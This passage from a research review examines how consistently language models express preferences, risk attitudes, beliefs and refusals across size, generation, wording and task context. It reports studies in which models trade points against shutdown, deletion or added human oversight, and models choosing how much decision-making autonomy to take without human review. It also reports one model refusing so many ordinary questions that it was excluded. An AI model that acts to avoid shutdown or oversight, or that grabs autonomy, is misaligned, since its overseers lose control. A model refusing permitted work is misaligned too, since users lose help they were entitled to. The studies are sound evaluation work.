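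A small drop doesn't even contradict the utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because that model gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose the comparison statement has a mean utility of 0 and a variance of 0.5. Tier 5 has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.5, while tier 6 has a higher mean of 1.2 but a variance of 1.5. Their win rates are

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.0}{\sqrt{1.0}}\right) \approx 84\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Phi\left(\frac{1.2}{\sqrt{2.0}}\right) \approx 80\%$$

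The win rate falls even though the utility rises. Only a fall from above 50% to below 50% would contradict rising mean utilities, so a fairer test of the utility finding would count only those falls.

The wording of the ladders may matter too. The original happiness statement has seven words, while tier 3 has 22 and tier 7 about 40. GLM-4.5 Hybrid's drop from tier 3 to tier 4 could be a reaction to the shorter, vaguer sentence. In one check, GPT-5.5 looked for steps that changed something besides the intended property. Only 9 of the 146 ladders passed at every step and 22 clearly failed. The other 115 were inconclusive, and the researchers did not exclude them on this check. Still, models that rank the tiers correctly 97% of the time in direct comparisons evidently understand the intended order. If wording explains the models' failures, their utilities change with rewording, which is also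 a problem for anyone who wants to treat the utilities as fixed.

The evidence about size is thin. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of the GPT-5.4 models, and three models from one family can't establish a trend. Ajayi and colleagues caution that distillation makes the effect of size hard to isolate. They conjecture that distillation makes the smaller model more coherent, but the experiment doesn't test this.

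The base model's 10.1% is even harder to interpret. The researchers scored it from its output probabilities rather than its written answers, which could reveal dips that rounding to whole answers would hide. Their appendix also describes the model's trend as strong but in the wrong direction, which conflicts with the trend test result. That test detects only increases, and it was significant in 87.4% of the model's curves. The assistant version, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, is at 79.5%. This gap is large enough to suggest that post-training matters, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

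### Points against penalties

In an earlier experiment, *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty: less computing hardware, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In the sixth, choosing 2 also earned the model free time. The intensity of the penalty or reward ranged from 0 to 10, and each model played 50 times at each level.

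Eight models and six versions make 48 combinations. In 23 of them (47.9%), intensity had a statistically significant effect on the choice. The researchers counted only five (10.4%) as meaningfully coherent, which required at least a medium-sized effect and a gradual change or sharp switch in one direction. They classed 26 (54.2%) as showing no trade-off.

Newer models didn't always respond to more of the six consequences. Gemini 1.5 Pro responded significantly to none and Gemini 2.5 Pro to all six, but GPT-5 responded to four, down from six for its predecessor GPT-4o. Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.1 each responded to one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to five.

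The 10.4% figure is a poor measure of coherence. A model that takes three points whatever the penalty has a coherent preference, and the prompt's instruction is to maximise points. Mikaelson and colleagues count this as no trade-off, though the same flat response would pass the ladder test. Their rule on direction is also strict. As the capability restriction varied, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranged from always taking the three points to never taking them, but they rated this very large effect weak because the change wasn't steady in one direction. With 50 runs per level, a true rate of 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so chance can produce a dip somewhere among eleven levels. The comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5 is more informative because it relies on significant responses rather than this rule. It suggests that a newer generation can respond to fewer kinds of consequence, perhaps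 because it sticks more firmly to the stated goal.

### Portfolios, prices and irrelevant options

Some of the standard tests economists use to measure the consistency of people's choices are too easy to reveal a trend in language models. In a 2023 study reviewed in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods. They scored the choices on an index where 1 means that some utility function could explain all of them. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in every domain, higher than human subjects, so later models had almost no room to improve. The same review describes a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model personas such as "economist" made its choices substantially less consistent.

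*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) used a more demanding design that measures coherence and one form of context-invariance in the same models. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios that differed only in expected return and standard deviation, answering with a single letter and without reasoning. For the open models, the researchers read the exact probability of each letter from the model's internal scores, which removes sampling noise. They also presented each menu in both orders to cancel position effects.

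Their transitivity score is the share of three-way comparisons in which the third choice agrees with the first two. For context-invariance, they added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than both of the others. Nobody should want it, so the odds between the original two should stay the same. If D is the change in the logarithm of those odds, the score is

$$I = \frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}}$$

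A score of 1 means no change. If the useless option moves a model from 50–50 to 73–27, D is about 1 and the score is 0.54.

The twelve models include four pairs, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same developer. The last column below roughly converts the shift into percentage points of expected return.

| Smaller → larger model | Transitivity | Stability score *I* | Approximate shift |
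|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 0.994 → 1.000 | 0.920 → 0.763 | 4.1 → 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B → 14B | 0.957 → 0.983 | 0.644 → 0.322 | 2.4 → 2.6 |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.586 → 0.301 | 1.8 → 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Sonnet 4.6 | 0.857 → 1.000 | 0.498 → 0.503 | 2.8 → 3.8 |

Transitivity was as high or higher in the larger model of every pair. Stability fell in three pairs and hardly changed in the fourth.

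Part of that fall is mechanical. If a model becomes more decisive and all its log odds double, D doubles too, even though the useless option distorts its valuations no more than before. The conversion in the last column corrects for this by calculating D from I and dividing it by the model's sensitivity to expected return, which Buchanan and Foster estimated separately. The conversion is approximate because I is an average over many menus. After this correction, there is still no general improvement with size. The larger Llama model looks steadier than the smaller one, the Qwen models look about equal, and the larger GPT-4o and Claude models look less steady.

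These shifts mostly changed how strongly a model preferred one portfolio, and would reverse a choice only when the two were nearly equal in value. Position bias also appeared in near-ties. When options A and B were the same portfolio, Llama 3.1 8B split its probability about 58–42 between the letters, and the 70B model about 87–13. Mazeika and colleagues found that order effects become rarer in larger models. Both results can hold if larger models have fewer near-ties but show stronger position bias in those that remain.

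Researchers can also test a preference by asking for it in two formats. People sometimes choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other, which psychologists call a preference reversal. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests for a similar mismatch in six models that valued flights, apartments and hotel rooms on behalf of a described user. The models estimated the most the user would pay for each item. In separate prompts, they estimated what price change would make two offers equally attractive. For example, if a $250 flight is worth $300 to the user and a $380 flight is worth $400, the second must become $30 cheaper to be equally attractive.

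The two formats favoured opposite offers, by more than sampling error could explain, in 6 of 48 comparisons for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5 for Llama 3.3 70B, but in only one each for GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen 3.6 27B. Qwen also had the fewest statistically significant disagreements between formats. But its answers deviated most from any single set of valuations for both flights and hotels, and noisy answers make a real disagreement harder to detect, so the low count doesn't show that Qwen was the most consistent. For apartments and hotels, the three proprietary models deviated less than the three open ones. The study therefore gives no clear ranking by size, and it tested the models' guesses about a user's preferences, not their own preferences.

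The direction of the trend may also depend on the type of question. According to *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), larger and more advanced models give rational answers less often to questions about preferences but more often to questions about beliefs.

### The part of the utility finding that holds up

These tests count against the idea that a model assigns each outcome a utility that stays the same when someone adds an option or asks for a price. Medical decisions give another reason to doubt it. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred from models' diagnoses how much more weight they gave to avoiding a missed illness than a false alarm. These weights explained many of each model's decisions, but the models couldn't accurately state them when asked. A utility function fitted to questionnaire answers might likewise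 differ from the one that best describes a model's decisions at work.

The claim that coherence rises with capability holds up better, at least over the range that Mazeika and colleagues studied. They tested models as small as a billion parameters, mostly from 2024 or earlier. Many of the small models in the ladder test are newer and may have gained some of their coherence through distillation from larger models, so the trend could be real but have levelled off among newer models.

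The claim that holds up best is that more capable models rank outcomes more consistently when they compare them directly. GPT-5.4's direct accuracy and the transitivity scores in the portfolio experiment both support it. The failures on the ladders contradict it less than they seem to. The fitted utilities predicted 92% of GPT-4o's held-out choices, an error rate of 8%. If the same error rate applied at each of six steps, about 60% of ladder curves would pass, which is close to the average that Ajayi and colleagues found. The error rates for held-out choices and for ladder steps measure different things, but a ranking can predict most single choices correctly and still fail somewhere along many sequences of seven.

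## Answers to reworded and repeated questions across sizes and generations

Mikaelson and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of successive models. They had fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, choose between a sure sum and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. Newer models' answers varied less between runs and between formats, and within each generation larger models varied less than smaller ones. But newer models mostly treat the gamble as an arithmetic problem, so their consistency may be weak evidence about their preferences.

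### From 550 choices to one number

The sure sum took eleven values, from 5 to 15 tokens, and each model answered 50 times at each value. Suppose a model takes the sure sum in 10% of runs at 7 tokens, 50% at 8 and 90% at 9. Its certainty equivalent is about 8 tokens, so it gives up 2 tokens of expected value to avoid the risk. The researchers located this point by fitting a smooth curve to the share of sure choices at each sum x:

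$$\Pr(\text{sure} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x)}}, \qquad \text{CE} = -\frac{\beta_0}{\beta_1}$$

The certainty equivalent (CE) is the sum at which the curve crosses 50%, and β₁ sets how steep the curve is.

The researchers estimated variation between runs by simulation, without repeating the whole experiment. They used the observed shares to simulate 2,000 new sets of answers, refitted the curve to each, and converted the spread of the results into a standard deviation. That figure is low when a model switches abruptly, for example by always gambling at 9 tokens and always taking the sure sum at 10, and higher when the switch is gradual. It therefore mostly measures how consistently the model chooses near its switching point.

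This variation fell with each generation at all three sizes, except that GPT-5.6 mini varied more than GPT-5.4 mini. Variation between formats also fell, although GPT-5.4 nano and mini were exceptions the researchers can't explain. For the OpenAI series, the formats differed in the way of answering (three ways), the order of the options (two orders), whether the eleven sums appeared together or separately, and whether the prompt asked for an explanation or only an answer. The researchers didn't reword the gamble for these models, so the trend across generations concerns format more than wording.

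The answers also moved towards risk neutrality. The full-size models' certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A value of about 9.5 counts as risk neutral because the sums are whole numbers, so if a model gambles at 9 and takes the sure sum at 10, where the two options tie, its curve crosses 50% halfway between 9 and 10.

The smaller models moved toward neutrality less directly. Between the GPT-4 generation and GPT-4.1, the mini version rose from 7.23 to 10.02, while the nano version fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality. So a company that replaced a small model with its successor could have got quite a different attitude to risk, even if each model was consistent on its own.

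### Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Four frontier models took a longer version of the test, which included 37 rewrites of the text and 31 added sentences that shouldn't affect a genuine preference. The first column of figures below shows the variation between runs, and the others show the largest difference in certainty equivalent between versions. All figures are in tokens, and higher numbers mean less stable answers.

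| Model | Repeated runs | Rewritten text | Added sentence | Option order | Sums together or apart | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.907 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is by far the least stable of the four. (The paper's text once calls it the most stable, but the figures show the opposite.) Its certainty equivalent moves by about 1.5 tokens, or 15% of the gamble's average value, depending on whether the eleven sums appear together. Some of the gap between models may come from their reasoning settings, since each ran with its provider's default. For rewritten text and added sentences, the researchers left out the fifth of versions with the most extreme results, so a zero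 there doesn't rule out an occasional large shift.

The next release, Claude Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers excluded it from their main analysis, whereas Opus 5 had refused none of 17,750 requests. In a scenario about an AI's autonomy, changing only the order of the options moved Opus 5.5's refusal rate from 89% with the gamble first to 1% with the sure option first. A safety filter returned these refusals without giving a reason, so the instability may lie in the filter and not in the model's choices.

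### A calculation or a preference

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that models have become steadier because more of them calculate the expected value. Results from the early OpenAI models fit this explanation. Those models' certainty equivalents were closer to the expected value when they saw all eleven sums together or explained their answers, both of which make the calculation easier.

But older models' written answers to more realistic scenarios show that they could usually do the calculation. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, and had two other language models classify 13,538 replies that went against the option with the higher expected value. Eleven of the fourteen models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies, and that value was rarely wrong. The older models then often gave the circumstances more weight, while newer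 models more often relied on the calculation alone. Among OpenAI's replies that followed the expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

The two findings are compatible. A model that must answer with a single letter can't write out its working, so skill at arithmetic may matter more there. In the scenarios, the change was in how much weight models gave to the result. The evidence for this is the models' own explanations, which the researchers caution often don't reflect how a model reached its choice.

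Consistently giving the same answer to a problem that can be calculated does not by itself show a stable preference. A pocket calculator returns 10 for half of 20 every time, and it has no attitude to risk. However, following the calculation when other considerations are available is itself a disposition, and older models had it to a lesser degree. The important question is how far this disposition extends beyond gambles with clear odds and payoffs.

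Like GPT-5.6 Sol, some other models grow more cautious at high stakes. As the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from accepting about 5% less than the average value to about 15% less, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% less to 24% less. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of the average value throughout. Qwen3-8B, with only 8 billion parameters, was therefore more consistent across stakes than the frontier models, although caution with large sums may be reasonable.

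A model can also be steady without maximising expected value. In scenarios where a bad result had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, models were cautious and stayed so when the researchers changed the prompt. Their certainty equivalents moved by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the range between the worst and best outcomes. In scenarios where the bad result was just a lower number, such as less revenue or fewer trips, models started out about equally cautious, but their certainty equivalents moved by 0.15 to 0.24 of the range.

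The researchers tentatively suggest that a model answers consistently when the situation points to one rule, whichever rule that is. When it could either maximise a number or show restraint, it has to decide anew in each answer, and small changes to the prompt can change the decision. They base this on only three scenarios of each type. Some of the instability also came from adding a sentence that told the model to maximise the quantity in question, which is arguably a good reason to change the answer. Still, if the researchers are right, GPT-5.6's consistency on the token gamble predicts its behaviour where one rule obviously applies, but is little help in predicting what it does when two rules conflict.

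Results are mixed on other tasks with no single correct sum. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investment portfolios. All were risk averse, to differing degrees, but the preferences inferred from their choices changed with the prompt. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives more support for a stable attitude to risk. It reports characteristic risk profiles for six frontier models playing poker, first against copies of themselves and then against one another.

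When playing copies of itself, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 16.7% of all hands and 80.7% of those it entered, which implies that it entered about 21% of hands. Against other models, it won 8.1% of all hands and 51.6% of those it entered, which implies an entry rate of about 16%. How often it entered hands changed fairly little, even though its results changed a lot. But the study had no older or smaller models for comparison, so it can't show a trend across sizes or generations.

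### The same gamble inside a story

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether a story changes a model's choice. They recorded how each model handled gambles without a story, with various averages and spreads, and compared this baseline with 21 other conditions. Eight were token gambles that differed in who received the tokens and what they were for. The other thirteen were realistic scenarios on subjects such as medicine, farming, pensions and an AI's access to tools.

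The context changed the answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13 conditions, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11, GPT-4o in 10 and DeepSeek V3 in 5. It changed the answers of the newer model from each of these families in at most one condition, a decision about teachers' pension savings. Some of the older models' sensitivity may have been noise, since their answers were more often too erratic to yield a usable certainty equivalent. The Llama and GLM families showed no comparable change between generations. Opus 5 became more cautious in 9 of the 13 scenarios, especially those about an AI's own autonomy, influence, energy or computing power.

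In one scenario, an AI chooses between two frameworks for making decisions without human review. The first lets it make a fixed number of every 100 decisions alone. The second allows either 80 or, if errors trigger a safety review, only 10, with equal odds. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated that the gamble averages 45 decisions and chose it over a sure 34. Opus 5 rejected the gamble even when the sure alternative was only 14. It wrote that its independence wasn't something to maximise, and that a framework prone to such errors was a bad one to work under.

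The newer models' indifference to context is an improvement only if the context gave them no good reason to answer differently. This scenario plausibly did give them one, because extra autonomy under a faulty framework isn't simply a benefit, as extra tokens might be. GPT, Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek converged on the bare numbers, but this isn't clear evidence of more settled values, because a context-sensitivity score doesn't distinguish firmness from inattention.

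The same ambiguity affects choices made for someone else. Five of nine current models were more cautious when the tokens went to a human than when they went to the model itself. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, valued the gamble at 9.60 tokens for itself and 7.76 for a person. GPT-5.6, Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B made no such distinction. People are often more careful with other people's money, so a model that ignores the recipient is steadier but arguably a worse agent. Qwen3-8B behaved like much larger models here, so insensitivity to the recipient doesn't come only with scale.

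### Size effects on questions with right answers

Most comparisons of model size use questions with right answers, and their results are mixed. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites an early finding that the standard deviation of scores across prompts was slightly higher for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-2-chat than for the 7-billion-parameter version (0.156 versus 0.133). In the larger version, scores on the best and worst prompts differed by 45 percentage points.

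Average scores can hide much of this instability. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked that paraphrases had equivalent meaning, then gave them to thirteen models at settings that remove sampling noise. On a set of short factual questions, scoring GPT-3.5 by its most common result across paraphrases, instead of its result on the original wording, changed its overall accuracy by only 2.3 points. Yet the two results differed for 21.8% of the questions, with gains on some offsetting losses on others. In Sadrieh's own experiments, the interaction between wording and question accounted for 54% of the variability on individual questions, so a wording that helps with one question often hurts with another.

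Within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, Faghih and colleagues found that consistency rose with size, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and also with reasoning. But a model that gets more questions right will also agree with itself more often. Suppose it answers each wording correctly with probability p, independently of the others. Two wordings then get the same grade with probability

$$P(\text{same grade}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

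On a set of school maths problems, accuracy in the Qwen3 family rose from 62.7% for the smallest model to 94.2% for the largest. By this formula, agreement would rise from 53% to 89% even if wording mattered as much as before. Answers to different wordings aren't independent, so the true effect is smaller, but in the same direction. These gains may not carry over to preferences, which have no right answer to converge on.

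Larger models can also look less consistent because they are more accurate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models, released over 24 months, on tasks that require actions as well as answers. Larger models were generally less affected by rephrasing and other disturbances, but often varied more between identical runs. The paper scores the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. A small model that always fails scores a perfect 1, while a larger one that succeeds 70% of the time scores 0.16. Some of the apparent decline in consistency could therefore come from larger models sometimes succeeding where smaller ones never do.

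*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that prompt sensitivity falls steadily as models get larger within a series. It also finds that assistant models are less sensitive than their base models, and that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, are generally more sensitive than dense models, which use all of them.

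Results are less clear-cut in tests that combine language with images. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) varied the format of multiple-choice questions about pictures. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had models score a recorded robot's progress towards a goal from 1 to 5, then reworded the goal. They counted a contradiction when the same recording received a 1 or 2 under one wording and a 4 or 5 under another. The table shows contradictions after the mildest rewording, which only replaced words with synonyms.

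| Family | Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Accuracy deviation across formats | 7.1 points (7B) | 2.6 points (32B) |
| Gemma 3 | Accuracy deviation across formats | 3.9 points | 5.9 points (27B) |
| Qwen3-VL | Recordings with contradictory scores | 15.3% (8B) | 13.6% (32B), 20.3% (235B) |
| Gemma 3 | Recordings with contradictory scores | 11.9% (12B) | 17.8% (27B) |
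| Llama 4 | Recordings with contradictory scores | 48.3% (Scout) | 27.1% (Maverick) |

In both studies, Google's Gemma 3 models got worse with size, while the Qwen models improved up to 32 billion parameters. This suggests that the effect of size depends on how a developer trains the family. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen model is a mixture of experts that uses about 22 billion parameters at a time, fewer than the dense 32-billion version. Its poorer result may reflect this design, and it isn't obvious which of the two should count as larger.

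Newer generations contradicted themselves less often on the robot test. The rate fell from 33.9% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for GPT-5.1, and from 59.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 27.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT improved less, from 37.9% to 30.0%, when the rewording turned an action into a description of the end state or the reverse. RoboReward-4B, a small model trained specifically to score robot recordings, contradicted itself on only 3.4% of recordings with synonyms, so relevant training reduced contradictions more than size or generation did on this task.

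Phrasing still affects how large models answer. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared accuracy on the same science questions in English and Spanish. Using several phrasings of each answer option narrowed the gap between the languages from 4.4 to 1.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, and from 4.0 to 2.7 points for the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.

The results least favourable to larger models come from Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*. They changed the politeness, punctuation, length and structure of 96 prompts and measured how much the text of each answer changed. On most measures, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were no steadier than versions with 1.5 to 3 billion, and some were less steady. Generation made no consistent difference. On a measure of change in meaning, where 0 means no change, Gemma 4 scored 0.178, against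 0.097 and 0.084 for two earlier Gemma models. Qwen3.5-9B was the steadiest of the eight open models at 0.080, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.056.

These scores partly reflect style because they compare the text of paragraph-length answers, so a model that makes the same point in different words looks unstable. The comparison of sizes also stops at 8 billion parameters, far below the range in which the larger Qwen models improved.

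### Beliefs under pressure

Extra conversation can change a model's answer even when the wording of the question stays the same. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added baits such as a wrong hint, a loosely related fact or the follow-up "Are you sure?". For every model family, there were some tests in which more than 15% of initially correct answers became wrong after a bait. That rate can include answers that would have changed on a second run anyway. Larger models generally scored higher both with and without the baits, but Mistral's largest model was consistently less stable than its smaller ones.

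Some beliefs may be easier to dislodge than others that a model holds just as confidently. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The belief about Oslo is more fragile. They define the stability of a belief P as the share of other statements x, among those the model doesn't reject, that leave P above a threshold t when the model takes x as given:

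$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of } x}$$

If a model's belief about Oslo stays above the threshold given 880 of the 1,000 other statements the model doesn't reject, the belief's stability is 0.88. The researchers estimated these probabilities from the models' internal activations and checked the measure by challenging the models in conversation. Among beliefs held with similar confidence, those with lower stability changed more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, though, and only 11 were clearly positive given the uncertainty.

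Across twelve models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, neither parameter count nor number of layers was consistently related to stability. Some of the smallest models had much less stable beliefs about medicine than larger ones in the same family, but this was mostly not the case for definitions of words. The comparison between models is rough because each has its own threshold, set by the least certain statement that still counts as one of its beliefs. A single borderline statement can lower the threshold and make all of a model's other beliefs look more stable.

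Training and subject matter had clearer effects. Assistant models had more stable beliefs than their base versions in most comparisons. Average stability was typically 0.88 for beliefs about city locations, 0.74 for definitions and 0.71 for medicine. Beliefs about city locations were the most stable in eleven of the twelve models.

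## Preferences and refusals when the task or situation changes

It isn't clear that more capable models' choices shift less when the task around a question changes. Trhlik and colleagues collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. They posed the questions on their own, within the three writing tasks described earlier, and within a fourth task, writing a script for a vlog (a video diary). The choices of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, shifted most often, and those of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, shifted least often. This comparison overstates how much more the capable models shift, because their answers are less noisy, which makes real shifts easier to detect.

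### Countries and outcomes inside a writing task

Each prompt began with a line naming the task and ended with an instruction to reason within that task. The model could write up to 768 tokens (word fragments) before choosing A or B. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiments without this reasoning.

In the country comparisons, four of the six traits are matters of taste, such as which country has cooler people, and two, democracy and life expectancy, are largely factual. For each trait and context, a model judged each of the 105 pairs of countries 40 times, 20 in each option order. For each trait, the researchers then tested whether the model's choices differed between each pair of contexts by more than chance would explain. Five contexts make ten pairs, so six traits give 60 tests per model. The table shows how many were significant.

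| Model | Matters of taste (of 40) | Factual traits (of 20) | Total (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 14 | 33 |

Some of the shifts went in the same direction across models. Compared with their own averages, all five models ranked countries of the Global South higher when writing a vlog script and countries of the Global North higher when answering the bare question. Random noise is unlikely to have moved five models from four developers the same way. An audit using only the bare question would find more favouritism towards the North than the same models show in other tasks.

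The models also chose between the fifty outcomes mentioned earlier, which include deaths prevented, sums of money, animals saved and an AI avoiding shutdown. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate set of utilities for each context. The rankings were broadly similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but on average 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

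Exchange rates varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and the sum of money that a model treated as equal to a human life varied by a factor of about 1.9. Part of this variation is noise, since the highest and lowest of five imperfect estimates will differ even if the true rate is the same in every context. Ranks shifted least for world events such as nuclear war, which are so extreme that they stay at one end of the ranking whatever the task.

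### Whether more capable models shift more

Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to context rises with capability, but the country data only weakly support this. Claude has the most significant shifts only because of the two factual traits. On matters of taste it had 19, while Qwen3-30B, presumably a much smaller model, had 20. A change in a model's answer about life expectancy from one writing task to another is a defect, but it isn't a change of preference.

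The two Llama models offer the closest comparison by size, although they belong to different releases. The gap between 15 and 22 significant tests could easily arise by chance even if the 60 tests were independent, and they aren't, because each context appears in four of the ten pairs.

The same change in utilities is also harder to detect in a noisier model. Suppose a model values two options equally in one context, and another context moves their utilities 0.3 apart. In the utility model described earlier, the favoured option's share of the choices becomes Φ(0.3/s), where s is the amount of noise in each choice. That share rises from 50% to 62% in a noisy model with s = 1, and to 84% in a steadier one with s = 0.3. With 40 answers per context, the sampling error in the difference between contexts is about 10 percentage points. A significance test would therefore usually miss the noisy model's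 shift and nearly always detect the steadier model's, although the context changed both models' utilities equally. The country tests also excluded choices that changed with option order, about a fifth of the total, which probably removed more data from the less decisive models.

The fifty-outcome experiment allows a check, because Trhlik and colleagues recorded how far the outcomes moved as well as how many moves were significant.

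| Model | Average move in rank | Significant moves | Median change in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 places | 12% | 1.69× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 places | 17% | 2.15× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.9 places | 18% | 2.49× |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.0 places | 29% | 2.33× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 places | 33% | 3.68× |

The larger Llama model's outcomes moved about half as far as those of the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, but more of the moves were significant. Claude's outcomes moved about as far as Llama-3.1-8B's, but nearly three times as many moves were significant. Claude's outcomes moved less than Llama-3.1-8B's in five of the six groups. The exception was money, where writing for Reddit changed how Claude ranked debts. Claude's money outcomes moved 4.0 places on average, compared with 1.6 for Llama-3.1-8B.

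How far outcomes move in the ranking isn't a fair measure either, because noise alone will move a small model's outcomes. A better comparison would measure how far they move between two batches of answers from the same context, and subtract that from how far they move between contexts.

The best support for the link with capability comes from exchange rates, which changed most in Claude for the median pair of outcomes. But the order of the two Llama models reverses for the most variable tenth of pairs, where rates changed at least 21-fold in the 8B model and at least 5-fold in the 70B model. Five models from four developers are too few to establish a trend in either direction, but they show that a frontier model's preferences can still depend a good deal on what it is writing.

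### Values on a questionnaire and in a dilemma

A model may also express different values on a questionnaire than when it has to make a decision. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten large models from 2024 and 2025 a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as security, benevolence and power. The models then chose between courses of action in 3,000 dilemmas taken from Reddit posts, where each option expressed one of the values. The correlation between the values expressed in the questionnaire and in the choices was only 0.32 for the models, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who did the same tasks.

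The low figure for models is uncertain. A correlation across ten values is imprecise (for a single model, 0.32 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.8), and adding more models barely helps when they all answer alike. In the dilemmas, every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or more, and the average model correlated at 0.99 with the average person. This much agreement suggests that the choices depended more on the options than on the respondents' values. If the benevolent option is usually the most sensible advice, most respondents will pick it whatever they value. The gap between questionnaire and dilemma would then be weak evidence of a conflict within the model.

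The models could usually identify the values. When asked to pick the option that best fitted a named value, four of them chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when they had to play a person who held that value. Rewording the prompt also changed choices in dilemmas less than it changed questionnaire scores. Across five versions of the prompt, the choices varied by 2.5% and the scores by 9.3%.

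The values a model expresses also depend on the length of its answer, at least in small models. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred value rankings from models' short decisions about everyday dilemmas. They then asked the same models for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values they preferred most, and inferred a second ranking from the order. In five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the rankings from short and long answers matched only weakly. Post-training improved the match modestly.

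That improvement is weak evidence that training can make a model's values more consistent across formats without changing its size. The order of arguments in an essay might reflect what makes the essay persuasive more than what the model would choose.

### Repeating a harmful request

Models can respond inconsistently to the same harmful request, even though developers train refusals directly and one might therefore expect them to be steadier than preferences. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, running each request 20 times across four temperatures. Another language model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. For 18–28% of requests, depending on the model, the 20 labels were not all the same.

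This measure makes small wobbles look large. If a model refuses a request with probability p each time, the chance that at least one of 20 answers differs is

$$P(\text{flip}) = 1 - p^{20}$$

At p = 0.99 this is already 18%. The average share of answers to a request that received its most common label is more informative, and it was 94–97%. The labelling model also caused some flips. Even at temperature 0, labels changed for 5–12% of requests, and for Qwen2.5-7B at least 9 of 81 such changes were labelling errors.

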